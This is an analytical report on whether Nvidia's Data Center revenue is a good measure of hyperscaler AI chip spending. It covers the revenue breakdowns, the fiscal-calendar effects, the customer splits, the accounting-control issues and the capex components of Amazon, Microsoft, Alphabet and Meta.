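# Nvidia's data center revenue as a measure of hyperscaler AI chip spending

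## What does Nvidia's data center revenue count, and how fast has it grown?

Nvidia, a California company that designs processors for artificial intelligence, reports its Data Center revenue every quarter. This revenue comes from selling chips, complete computer systems, networking equipment and software for data centers. It was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about seven times the total for all of fiscal 2023.

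Analysts follow Nvidia's data center revenue partly as a proxy for what hyperscalers spend on AI chips. Hyperscalers are the few companies that build and run data centers on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, though some counts add Oracle. They are Nvidia's biggest customers. They publish their total capital expenditure (capex), which is the money they spend on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment, but not how much of it goes on AI chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, does publish its sales.

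### What the figure contains

Nvidia's Data Center revenue includes more than chip sales. According to *Business*, the opening chapter of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 annual report, customers typically receive the equipment as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules, along with software and services". The central product is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that performs many calculations at once. Nvidia also sells CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside GPUs, and the networking equipment that connects them: NVLink connections and switches, plus adapters, cables and switches for the InfiniBand and Ethernet standards. The revenue also includes paid software licenses.

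Not all of this equipment runs AI. The same chapter lists data processing, graphics and scientific computing among its uses, and public bodies and startups among its buyers. Nvidia does not report AI revenue separately. Some of the revenue may also come from racks that hold another company's processors, because in fiscal 2026 Nvidia introduced NVLink Fusion, which lets hyperscalers connect their own chips to Nvidia's systems.

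Nvidia's data center revenue leaves out its sales for gaming, workstations and cars, which made up about 10% of its total revenue in fiscal 2026. It also leaves out what hyperscalers buy elsewhere, including custom chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, other suppliers' processors, buildings and power equipment.

Data Center is one of the end markets Nvidia uses to break down its revenue, although news reports, including Fortune (2026), often call it a segment. In accounting, a segment is a part of a company whose results top management reviews separately, and Nvidia has two: Compute & Networking, and Graphics. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to the fiscal 2026 accounts, lists Data Center in a separate table of revenue by end market. Data Center revenue that year was $193.7 billion, and Compute & Networking revenue was $193.5 billion. At least $258 million of Data Center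 sales, the difference before rounding, must therefore belong to the Graphics segment. The amount is probably larger, because Compute & Networking also includes products for cars. The mismatch is negligible for estimating chip purchases but matters more for profit, because the note gives operating income for Compute & Networking ($130.1 billion) and no exact equivalent for Data Center.

### When Nvidia books a sale

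Nvidia records product revenue at about the time it hands over the goods. An older statement of the policy, *Revenue Recognition*, treats delivery as occurring "upon shipment provided title and risk of loss have passed to the customer". Under current accounting rules, a company records revenue when control passes to the customer, which for physical goods usually happens at about the same time. The customer here is the direct customer, meaning the company that Nvidia invoices. That is often a server maker, so Nvidia can record a sale before the hyperscaler buying the server has a working machine.

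Customers may pay before or after delivery. In its filing for the July 2026 quarter, NVIDIA (2026) said that payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but that some creditworthy customers building large data centers have 90 days to a year to pay. Unpaid customer invoices rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July. Nvidia also received $15.6 billion in customer advances in the first half of fiscal 2027, which it counts as revenue only once it delivers. Data center revenue therefore records deliveries and is a poor guide to orders or cash in any one quarter.

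According to NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the company deducts expected returns, rebates and marketing funds from revenue, so the reported figure is closer to what customers pay than list prices would be. When a contract covers several products or services, Nvidia divides the total price among them in proportion to what each would sell for separately. For a complete rack, this division probably partly determines how much revenue counts as compute and how much as networking.

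### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the year in which it ends (Our World in Data, 2026). Fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so it nearly matches calendar 2025. The first three quarters end on the last Sundays of April, July and October.

The names of Nvidia's fiscal quarters are easy to misread. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* covers what Nvidia calls the third quarter of fiscal 2027. For its third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended a year earlier, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion, less than half the figure in that title.

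Nvidia's fiscal quarters end three to five weeks after those of the hyperscalers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which follow the calendar. Because Nvidia's sales are rising, its fiscal quarters include more revenue than the corresponding calendar quarters. If sales were spread evenly within each fiscal quarter, Nvidia's revenue for the quarter ending in October would be roughly $4 billion, or 4%, higher than its revenue for July to September. By the same calculation, revenue for fiscal 2026 would be about $7 billion, or just under 4%, higher than for calendar 2025.

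Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks. The extra week falls in the fourth quarter, which will have 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, giving Nvidia almost 8% more selling time.

### Growth since fiscal 2023

The table uses Nvidia's annual accounts and quarterly releases. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and growth is measured against the same period a year earlier. Compute and networking may not add up to the total because of rounding.

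| Period | End date | Data Center revenue | Growth | Compute | Networking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2023 | 29 January 2023 | about 15 | – | – | – |
| Fiscal 2024 | 28 January 2024 | 47.5 | over 200% | 39.0 | 8.6 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 26 January 2025 | 115.2 | 142% | 102.2 | 13.0 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 25 January 2026 | 193.7 | 68% | 162.4 | 31.4 |
| First quarter, fiscal 2027 | 26 April 2026 | 75.2 | 92% | 60.4 | 14.8 |
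| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | 26 July 2026 | 89.0 | 117% | – | – |
| Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | 25 October 2026 | 107.6 | 110% | – | – |

Percentage growth slowed through fiscal 2026 and then picked up again. Data center revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 adds up to $271.8 billion, 40% more than in all of fiscal 2026 and roughly twice as much as in the same three quarters a year before.

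Data Center has also grown to more than 90% of NVIDIA's revenue. NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) lists total revenue of $27.0 billion, flat on the previous year, with Data Center making up a little over half. Using total revenue as a measure of data center sales would have overstated them by about 80% that year, but by less than 8% in the October 2026 quarter, when NVIDIA reported total revenue of $115.8 billion.

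The October figure comes from an earnings release, and Nvidia has not published the full quarterly filing that normally follows. It missed the deadline because of weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The company has also withdrawn its January assessment of those controls but found no resulting errors in its earlier financial statements, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). There is no sign that the $107.6 billion is wrong, but it is less well supported than the earlier figures in the table.

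### Compute and networking

The split between compute and networking gives a first estimate of how much Data Center revenue overstates spending on processors. Networking's share of that revenue fell from 18% in fiscal 2024 to 11% in fiscal 2025, then rose to 16% in fiscal 2026 and 20% in the April 2026 quarter. Treating all Data Center revenue as compute would therefore overstate compute revenue by 13% in fiscal 2025 and about 25% in the April quarter, so no fixed correction works for the whole series.

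Nvidia's networking revenue grew 142% in fiscal 2026, compared with 59% for compute. Nvidia attributed the networking growth to the introduction of NVLink in its newer rack systems and to growth in Ethernet and InfiniBand. NVLink connects the GPUs within a rack so that they can work as one machine. Nvidia counts it as networking, though a buyer might well think of it as part of the computer. Compute includes CPUs and other system parts as well as GPUs, so compute revenue is also an upper limit on what customers pay for AI chips in the narrow sense.

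The latest networking figure in Nvidia's earnings releases is $14.8 billion for the April 2026 quarter, up 199% from a year earlier. In the same release, Nvidia also introduced a different way of dividing its business.

### The new categories of fiscal 2027

In that release, NVIDIA (2026) replaced its old end markets with two "market platforms", Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and mobile-network base stations. Within Data Center there are now two parts:

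- Hyperscale revenue comes from "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies".
- AI clouds, industrial and enterprise revenue, which Nvidia shortens to ACIE, comes from everyone else: specialist AI cloud companies, other businesses, and national AI projects.

The definition of Hyperscale does not include a list of companies. Oracle fits the definition because it runs a public cloud, though many lists of hyperscalers omit it.

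The change does not seem to have affected what Data Center includes as a whole. Edge Computing revenue was $6.4 billion in the April quarter, up 10% from the previous quarter, which puts the previous quarter at about $5.8 billion. Under the old categories, NVIDIA had reported total revenue of $68.1 billion for that previous quarter and Data Center revenue of $62.3 billion, a difference of $5.8 billion. Edge Computing therefore combines the old non-data-center markets, and the Data Center totals in the table are comparable throughout.

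The old categories, compute and networking, divided the revenue by product, while the new ones divide it by customer, so the parts are not comparable. For the July quarter, NVIDIA (2026) gave no compute and networking figures in its release. It instead split the revenue into $48.7 billion for Hyperscale and $40.3 billion for the rest, as Fortune reported. Analysts could previously subtract networking from the total but could not isolate the largest buyers. The Hyperscale figure now isolates those buyers, but analysts have to assume networking's share to subtract it. They could use the 20% from the April quarter, but that is an average over all customers, and hyperscalers may buy a different mix.

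### Why revenue growth is not growth in the number of chips

Data Center revenue doubled over the year to October 2026, but the number of GPUs Nvidia shipped probably rose by less. Newer GPUs have generally cost more than the ones they replace, and Nvidia now supplies more of the machine around each one.

The second change, shown in the annual report, is that Nvidia moved from mostly selling HGX systems in its Hopper generation to selling what it calls full-scale data center solutions in the next generation, Blackwell. HGX systems were typically boards of eight GPUs that a server maker built into its own product. One Blackwell design joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a liquid-cooled system, with the NVLink switches that connect them. Nvidia's revenue per GPU can therefore rise even if the price of the GPU stays the same. Part of that rise is new spending by the buyer, and part is money that used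 to go to other suppliers.

Nvidia's profit margins loosely fit this account. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from 75.0% in fiscal 2025 to 71.1% in fiscal 2026. The company attributed the drop to the move to full systems and a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips, which were made for China and had no buyers because of US export rules. The charge accounts for about 2.1 of the 3.9 percentage points. Full systems could explain much of the rest, since they contain more parts that Nvidia has to buy from suppliers.

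Excluding networking removes some of the distortion. Total Data Center revenue grew 92% in the year to the April quarter, while compute revenue grew 77%. Removing more of the distortion would require prices or quantities, which Nvidia doesn't publish. When it began shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the October quarter, it gave no shipment count or average price for the systems (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

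Revenue is the number of GPUs multiplied by the revenue per GPU, including the equipment that comes with it, so revenue grows faster than the number of GPUs when revenue per GPU rises. October's growth of 110% means that revenue was 2.1 times its level a year before. If revenue per GPU had risen 30%, the number of GPUs would have grown about 62% (2.1 / 1.3 ≈ 1.62). If revenue per GPU had risen 50%, the number would have grown 40%. The number of GPUs doesn't measure computing power either, because a newer chip does more work than an older one.

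## How much of Nvidia's revenue comes from hyperscalers?

Nvidia attributed $60.1 billion of its Data Center revenue, or 56%, to hyperscalers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's earnings filing. Counting the whole $107.6 billion as hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia would overstate those purchases by 79%.

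### How the split has changed

Hyperscale's share of Nvidia's Data Center revenue fell from about 69% to 56% over the year to October 2026. Hyperscale revenue grew about 71%, while total Data Center revenue grew 110%. The 2025 Hyperscale figure behind these estimates is derived from the rest of Data Center revenue. AI clouds, industrial and enterprise revenue grew 195% to $47.5 billion, so it was about $16.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* puts total Data Center revenue for that quarter at $51.2 billion, which leaves about $35.1 billion for Hyperscale.

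That comparison probably exaggerates the trend, because the October 2025 quarter looks unusual. For the July 2026 quarter, S&P Global (2026) reports year-over-year growth of 102% for Hyperscale and 138% for the rest of Data Center. Those rates imply a hyperscale share of 59% in the July 2025 quarter, ten points lower than three months later. The implied July 2025 revenues for the two parts add up to $41.0 billion, which matches the total implied by Data Center's 117% growth, so the method seems sound.

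The table compares the quarters in billions of dollars. The 2025 amounts and the April 2026 split are calculated from rounded growth rates, not restated by Nvidia. The April split uses Fortune's report that Hyperscale revenue rose 13% between the April and July quarters. The last column shows how far total Data Center revenue exceeds Hyperscale revenue.

| Quarter ended | Hyperscale | AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | Hyperscale share | Overstatement |
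| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | about 24.1 | about 16.9 | 59% | 70% |
| October 2025 | about 35.1 | about 16.1 | 69% | 46% |
| April 2026 | about 43.1 | about 32.1 | 57% | 74% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% | 83% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% | 79% |

Hyperscale revenue was $24.6 billion higher than a year earlier in the July 2026 quarter and $25.0 billion higher in the October quarter. Although the dollar increases were similar, the growth rate fell from 102% to 71% because revenue was already much higher in October 2025 than in July 2025. Between the July and October quarters of 2026, Hyperscale revenue grew 23%, faster than the 18% growth in the rest.

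Most of the shift away from hyperscalers seems to have happened in the winter of 2025–26, when revenue from other customers doubled within two quarters. Their share has changed little since. Fortune reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that non-hyperscale customers would make up "roughly half of our data center business". They made up 45% in the July quarter and 44% in the October quarter.

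Analysts have found the split harder to predict than the total. S&P Global reported that Data Center revenue for July beat expectations by 3.6%, while Hyperscale revenue beat them by 11.7% and the rest of Data Center revenue fell 4.1% short. Analysts had apparently expected a nearly even split. Nvidia did not publish this breakdown before fiscal 2027, so earlier estimates of hyperscaler purchases probably contain errors at least as large.

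### Which companies Nvidia counts

Nvidia does not name the companies in its Hyperscale category, but Fortune gave Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as examples. Kress said the other group also includes data centers that companies run on their own sites or keep disconnected from the internet.

Oracle's public cloud fits the definition, but some other large buyers are harder to classify. CoreWeave rents computing to the public, but it belongs in the other group because it is a specialist AI cloud company. Chinese internet companies could also meet the definition, though US export rules limit what they can buy.

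The $60.1 billion is therefore an upper limit on Nvidia's revenue from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta in the October quarter. If Oracle and other companies accounted for 10% of Hyperscale revenue, the four would have bought about $54 billion of Nvidia products. Nvidia doesn't publish the data needed to replace the assumed 10% with the actual share.

### The customers behind the letters

Nvidia's filings also contain an older measure of concentration, the share of revenue from each large customer. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, though not the customer's name, and Nvidia labels these customers with letters. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its total revenue, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026).

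Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion for the two quarters, so the three customers bought about $28 billion, $27 billion and $23 billion of its products, or $78 billion in total. The way Nvidia sells its products makes it doubtful that these customers are Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, or a similar trio, although their total would fit within the roughly $92 billion of hyperscale revenue over the same six months.

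According to Nvidia's annual reports, its direct customers, the companies it invoices, include distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators (firms that assemble and install complete systems). Its indirect customers, which include cloud providers and consumer internet companies, get Nvidia products through those firms. Some end users buy directly and then hire another company to finish the build, so a hyperscaler could be one of the customers Nvidia identifies by letter.

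In fiscal 2025, Nvidia billed about $20.6 billion, or 16% of its revenue, to customers in Taiwan, which is far more than Taiwan's own data centers are likely to have needed. This suggests that much of the equipment went to contract server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which are based in Taiwan and build machines for American cloud companies. Their foreign subsidiaries may also buy from Nvidia, in which case billing addresses would understate their purchases.

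In its annual report for fiscal 2024, Nvidia said its largest direct customer accounted for 13% of revenue. It estimated that one indirect customer, which bought through several firms including that direct customer, accounted for about 19%, more than any direct customer.

The combined share of revenue from direct customers that meet the 10% disclosure threshold has risen since fiscal 2024, when it was 13%. In fiscal 2025, three customers accounted for 12%, 11% and 11%, or 34% together. In the first half of fiscal 2026, two accounted for 20% and 15%, or 35% together. The combined share reached 44% in the first half of fiscal 2027, although the largest single share fell from 20% to 16%. The threshold can make these totals jump, because a customer that grows from 9% to 10% adds ten points at once.

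The percentages for lettered customers don't measure Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers. If Microsoft moved an order from one server maker to another, those percentages would change even though Microsoft bought the same amount. One server maker can also build for several hyperscalers and for AI cloud companies.

### From Nvidia to a cloud company

Blackwood reports that Vera Rubin racks built by Nvidia's partners were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle's cloud, CoreWeave and Nebius. To show where the different figures come from, here is roughly how a typical sale of a single rack to one of the large clouds would go.

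1. The cloud company agrees with Nvidia on how much equipment it will get, and orders racks from a contract server maker.
2. Nvidia sells the server maker the boards that carry the GPUs and CPUs, along with networking parts. It records revenue when it hands them over.
3. The server maker adds the frame, cooling, power equipment and other components, then assembles and tests the rack.
4. The cloud company receives the rack and pays the server maker. The whole price goes into its capex.

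Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Nvidia sells parts to a server maker for $3.0 million, and the server maker sells the finished rack to a cloud company for $3.5 million. Nvidia records $3.0 million of revenue, the server maker records $3.5 million, and the cloud company records $3.5 million of capex. Adding the two suppliers' revenues would count Nvidia's parts twice. Counting only Nvidia's revenue would miss $0.5 million, or 14%, of what the cloud company paid.

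Nvidia's sale and the cloud company's spending can also fall in different periods. If Nvidia delivers the parts in mid-October and the server maker delivers the rack in December, Nvidia records the sale in its October quarter, but the cloud company records the capex in the last quarter of the calendar year. While sales are growing quickly, this delay makes Nvidia's revenue run ahead of hyperscalers' spending.

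In its customer disclosures, Nvidia would count this rack under the server maker's letter. In its new split, it would presumably count the same sale as Hyperscale, because that category is based on the type of company using the equipment, so Nvidia has to know where the server maker's racks will end up. Its earlier filings described indirect customers' shares as estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. The Hyperscale figure probably rests on similar information, so it is less exact than an invoice total, though still more useful than the lettered percentages.

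The two parts of the split add up to Data Center revenue, so Hyperscale revenue must be measured at Nvidia's own prices, excluding anything server makers add.

### Chips that hyperscalers rent

Hyperscalers also use Nvidia chips they don't buy, by renting capacity from AI cloud companies, some of which Nvidia helps to finance. In September 2025, Nebius announced a contract worth $17.4 billion through 2031 to supply Microsoft with dedicated GPU capacity from a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Microsoft can take more capacity, which would raise the contract's value to about $19.4 billion.

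Nebius buys these chips, so Nvidia most likely counts the sale in its AI clouds, industrial and enterprise category, even though Microsoft uses the machines. Microsoft pays Nebius roughly $3 billion a year, which also covers the building, power, staff and Nebius's profit, so the contract value can't simply be added to Microsoft's chip purchases. The timing differs too, because Nebius pays Nvidia on delivery while Microsoft pays Nebius over several years.

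Hyperscale revenue correctly leaves out rented capacity when the aim is to estimate what hyperscalers spend on buying chips, but it is too low as an estimate of how much Nvidia computing they control. If a fifth of the $47.5 billion in the October quarter went into machines that hyperscalers rent, the equipment for their use would come to $69.6 billion, 16% more than the Hyperscale figure. The one-fifth is only an illustration, since Nvidia doesn't report how AI cloud companies divide their capacity among tenants.

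Hyperscalers also buy chips to rent to software firms, banks and AI developers, so Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue does not measure how much computing Amazon or Microsoft needs for its own products.

### The frontier AI labs' share

Nvidia estimates that frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models, account for about 15% of its data center revenue in 2026. That share of its data center revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 would be about $41 billion.

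The labs' share overlaps with the split between Hyperscale and other customers, since those two categories already add up to all of Data Center revenue. When OpenAI uses Nvidia machines in Microsoft's data centers, for example, Microsoft is the buyer, so the sale should count as Hyperscale. When a lab rents from CoreWeave, the sale should count under other customers.

Nvidia has not said how much of the 15% ran through hyperscalers. If all of it did, the labs would account for more than a quarter of Hyperscale revenue, and hyperscalers' purchases for other uses would make up only about 41% of Data Center revenue. If none of it did, those purchases would make up 56%. Adding the 15% to the Hyperscale share would be a mistake in either case.

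### How reliable the figures are

In 2025, Nvidia changed how it breaks down revenue by country, which made its customers harder to trace. It used to assign revenue by the customer's billing address and now uses the location of the customer's headquarters. As a result, Singapore disappeared from the breakdown, according to *SEC examines Nvidia's accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008* (Dina, 2026).

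Billing addresses were a poor guide to where the equipment went. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026) reports that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.6 billion, or 18% of revenue, in fiscal 2025, while deliveries to Singapore made up less than 2%. Headquarters are a better guide to who controls a purchase, but outsiders can no longer see how much revenue passes through Singapore. Dina cites a Financial Times report that Singapore revenue rose 70% to $104 billion before Nvidia stopped publishing the figure. A 70% rise from $23.6 billion would give only about $40 billion, so the two accounts must cover different periods or measure different things.

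The change moved revenue between countries but did not affect the total. It has drawn attention because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company disclosures, is examining Nvidia's accounting. Reuters and The New York Times both reported the inquiry on 20 November 2026 and mentioned the geographic change, though neither could say which accounting issues the SEC was examining. One source told the Times the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to civil charges.

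Some of the scrutiny concerns Megaspeed, an AI cloud company based in Singapore. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's internal records list about $13.3 billion in hardware and related transactions involving Megaspeed across 2024 and 2025, but do not show whether every transaction was completed. That is about 4% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue for fiscal 2025 and 2026 combined. Sales to an AI cloud company would also normally fall outside the Hyperscale category, so even a large correction to the Megaspeed figure might barely change the estimate of hyperscaler purchases.

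Nvidia usually files its full quarterly report, the Form 10-Q, on the day it announces its results, but in November it posted a supplementary document and promised the report "in the coming weeks", as footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle* (2026) noted. On 4 December, the day of the deadline, it notified the SEC of the delay and said it planned to file within a five-day extension, according to Dina's *Nvidia misses 10-Q deadline after finding 'material weaknesses' in controls* (2026).

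The notice withdrew two earlier assurances, both about internal controls, the procedures that are meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts:

- management's conclusion that Nvidia's controls over financial reporting were effective as of 25 January 2026
- the report on those controls by Nvidia's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for fiscal 2026, had relied on both. The company told investors to stop relying on them after its audit committee decided this on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). It did not withdraw the financial statements, and it has found no resulting errors in them and restated no revenue.

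The weaknesses concern how senior managers disclosed potential conflicts of interest and how the company handled internal complaints. They are not findings that Nvidia recorded sales incorrectly, but they are relevant to the accounts because Nvidia's policy didn't specify when staff had to escalate complaints, including those about accounting. According to the notice, such failures "could result in a material misstatement" (quoted in Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*).

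Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told MarketWatch that the absence of a misstatement "appears to remove the bigger risk", but Nvidia's reviews are ongoing. After Nvidia missed a 10-Q deadline in 2006, it had to restate three years of accounts, although those errors concerned the cost of employee stock options, not revenue.

One current review could affect revenue more directly. Nvidia is re-evaluating certain shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan, along with "any associated accounting", according to Bomey. It has not said how large the shipments were or who bought them. For scale, 1% of Data Center revenue in the October quarter was $1.1 billion, compared with $47.5 billion from customers other than hyperscalers.

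## How does hyperscaler capital spending divide among chips, networking, buildings and power?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent $210 billion on capital projects and equipment between July and September 2026, roughly 60% of it on servers and networking equipment. Most of the rest went to buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses. AI chips alone probably cost them between $43 billion and $72 billion, or 20% to 34% of the total.

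### What the four companies spent

*Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the companies' results, reports that combined capex was 84% higher than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table uses that tally, except for Microsoft's amount, which comes from *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars and exclude Oracle.

| Company | July–September capex | Growth in a year | 2026 guidance | What the quarterly figure includes |
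| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | about 220 | Purchases and finance leases, for the cloud business and for retail |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | 195–205 | Cash purchases of property and equipment |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 30% | about 170 | Purchases and new finance leases |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 135–145 | Cash purchases and repayments on finance leases |
| Total | 210.2 | 84% | 720–740 | |

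In January the guidance, with an estimate for Microsoft, totaled just over $640 billion. To meet their current guidance, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and Meta $49–59 billion. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion. Together the three would spend at least $162 billion, compared with $131.5 billion in the third quarter. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet also expects a significant increase.

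Amazon's total is the least useful of the four for estimating chip purchases because it includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65% of Amazon's capex. Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73%, which doesn't match his dollar amounts. His growth rates imply that Amazon's other capex rose from about $11 billion to about $28 billion in one quarter. That increase would lower the apparent share of chips, calculated as Nvidia's revenue divided by Amazon's total capex, even if AWS's spending hadn't changed.

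The other main inconsistency is how companies count finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases. Microsoft includes the value of the leased asset in capex when the lease begins, though it pays over many years. Meta counts repayments as it makes them, and Alphabet's figure excludes finance leases. Amazon's quarterly figure in the table includes them, but its $220 billion forecast is for cash capex, so the two are not quite comparable.

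Microsoft has also changed which leases count as capex. In July it extended the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the change would make more of its future leases operating leases. Operating leases are ordinary rentals and stay out of capex. Under one accounting test, a lease is not an operating lease if it covers most of the asset's useful life, which in practice often means 75% or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so Microsoft can rent the same building on the same terms and report less capex.

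Meta keeps some construction out of its capex by sharing ownership of data centers. Fitzgerald reports that Meta holds 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the sites starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors would fund about $33 billion of the cost.

### Estimates from what the companies disclose

Alphabet and Microsoft each give a rough division of their spending, which allows an estimate from the top down.

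Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter, and 35% on data centers. Technical infrastructure made up the "vast majority" of its $51.4 billion in capital spending, but not all of it. Applying the 65% to the full amount therefore gives a slightly high estimate of $33.4 billion for servers and networking.

That 65% can't be compared directly with Alphabet's earlier figures, because the company now groups networking with servers rather than with data centers. In July it expected to spend around 60% on servers and 40% on data centers and networking together, according to S&P Global (2026), and Converge Digest reported the same split for the third quarter of 2025. If servers still took 60%, networking would account for about 5%, but both percentages are approximate, so the true figure could easily be several points off.

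Networking made up 20% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in the April 2026 quarter, so a 5% networking share would also look low by comparison. Part of the gap may come from how buyers classify equipment, since a buyer may record the NVLink switches inside a rack as part of a server.

Microsoft divides its capex by how long the assets last. In the third quarter about three quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. A year earlier the share was roughly half of $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), and in the second quarter of 2026 it was two thirds of $41 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In dollars, the change looks like this:

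| Quarter | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | about $17.5 billion | about $17.5 billion |
| April–June 2026 | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| July–September 2026 | about $34 billion | about $11 billion |

Spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled in a year, while spending on long-lived assets fell by about a third. Not all of this change reflects a shift towards chips.

 

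财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reported that finance leases made up a smaller share of Microsoft's capital spending in the latest quarter. The new rule on building lives also tends to lower that share. Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets partly reflects higher memory and storage prices, so it can grow without the company installing more processors.

Meta and Amazon give no comparable split. If Meta and AWS spent between 65% and 75% of their capex on servers and networking, as Alphabet and Microsoft did, that would add $23–26 billion for Meta and $33–38 billion for AWS, bringing the total for the four companies to $123–132 billion. This total is an upper limit on AI chip spending because it also includes ordinary servers, storage and networking equipment.

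### The cost of a gigawatt

The other approach starts with the price of each component in an AI data center. Builders describe a data center's size by its electrical power, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Nvidia's own estimate is the higher of two well-known ones from 2025. On Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call, chief executive Jensen Huang said a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia's part is about $35 billion. In November he estimated that part at around $30 billion for Blackwell systems, up from $20–25 billion for Hopper, and expected it to be higher for Rubin.

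The research firm Bernstein estimated in October 2025 that the whole gigawatt would cost about $35 billion, as much as Nvidia's part alone in Huang's August estimate. Its breakdown was roughly:

- GPUs: 39%, or $14 billion
- networking: 13%, or $5 billion
- land and buildings: 10%, or $3.5 billion
- other server parts, power equipment, cooling and the remaining items: 38%, or $13 billion

GPUs and networking come to about $18 billion per gigawatt in this estimate, roughly half of the $35 billion that Huang attributes to Nvidia. Huang's figure also includes CPUs and other system components, which explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from differences in prices and in how a gigawatt is defined.

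Reasonable changes to those two assumptions can raise the estimated cost by more than 60% without any change in the technology. Suppose a rack draws 130 kilowatts and costs $3.5 million. If the gigawatt is the power supplied to the whole site, and cooling and electrical losses use a fifth of it, the remaining 800 megawatts can run about 6,150 racks, costing $21.5 billion. If the gigawatt is the power available to the computers, it can run about 7,700 racks, costing $27 billion. Also raising the price to $4.5 million per rack brings the total to about $35 billion.

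Nvidia also has a commercial interest in presenting its products as the main part of the investment. Huang's estimate could still be consistent with the much lower share of Nvidia products in actual capex. His estimate is for a finished site filled with Nvidia machines, while hyperscalers also buy ordinary cloud servers, install their own chips and pay for buildings that are still empty.

### Chips from other suppliers

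Nvidia's sales exclude hyperscalers' custom chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and the GPUs they buy from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival. Microsoft said in July 2026 that its Maia 200 chip was supporting both OpenAI's models and its own, with 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet. Microsoft also plans to install AMD's Helios racks alongside Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

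Suppliers' revenue roughly indicates the size of these purchases. Broadcom, which helps design and supplies Google's TPUs, reported about $20 billion of AI revenue for the fiscal year that ended in early November 2025. AMD's data center revenue for calendar 2025 was $16.6 billion, which brings the total to about $37 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's compute sales to hyperscalers in fiscal 2026 were probably around $100 billion, assuming hyperscalers bought a little over 60% of its compute products.

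The resulting ratio of 37% has errors in both directions. Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking chips, AMD's data center revenue includes ordinary server CPUs, and both companies have other customers. But the sum leaves out most of what Amazon pays for Trainium, a chip it develops in-house and has made through other suppliers.

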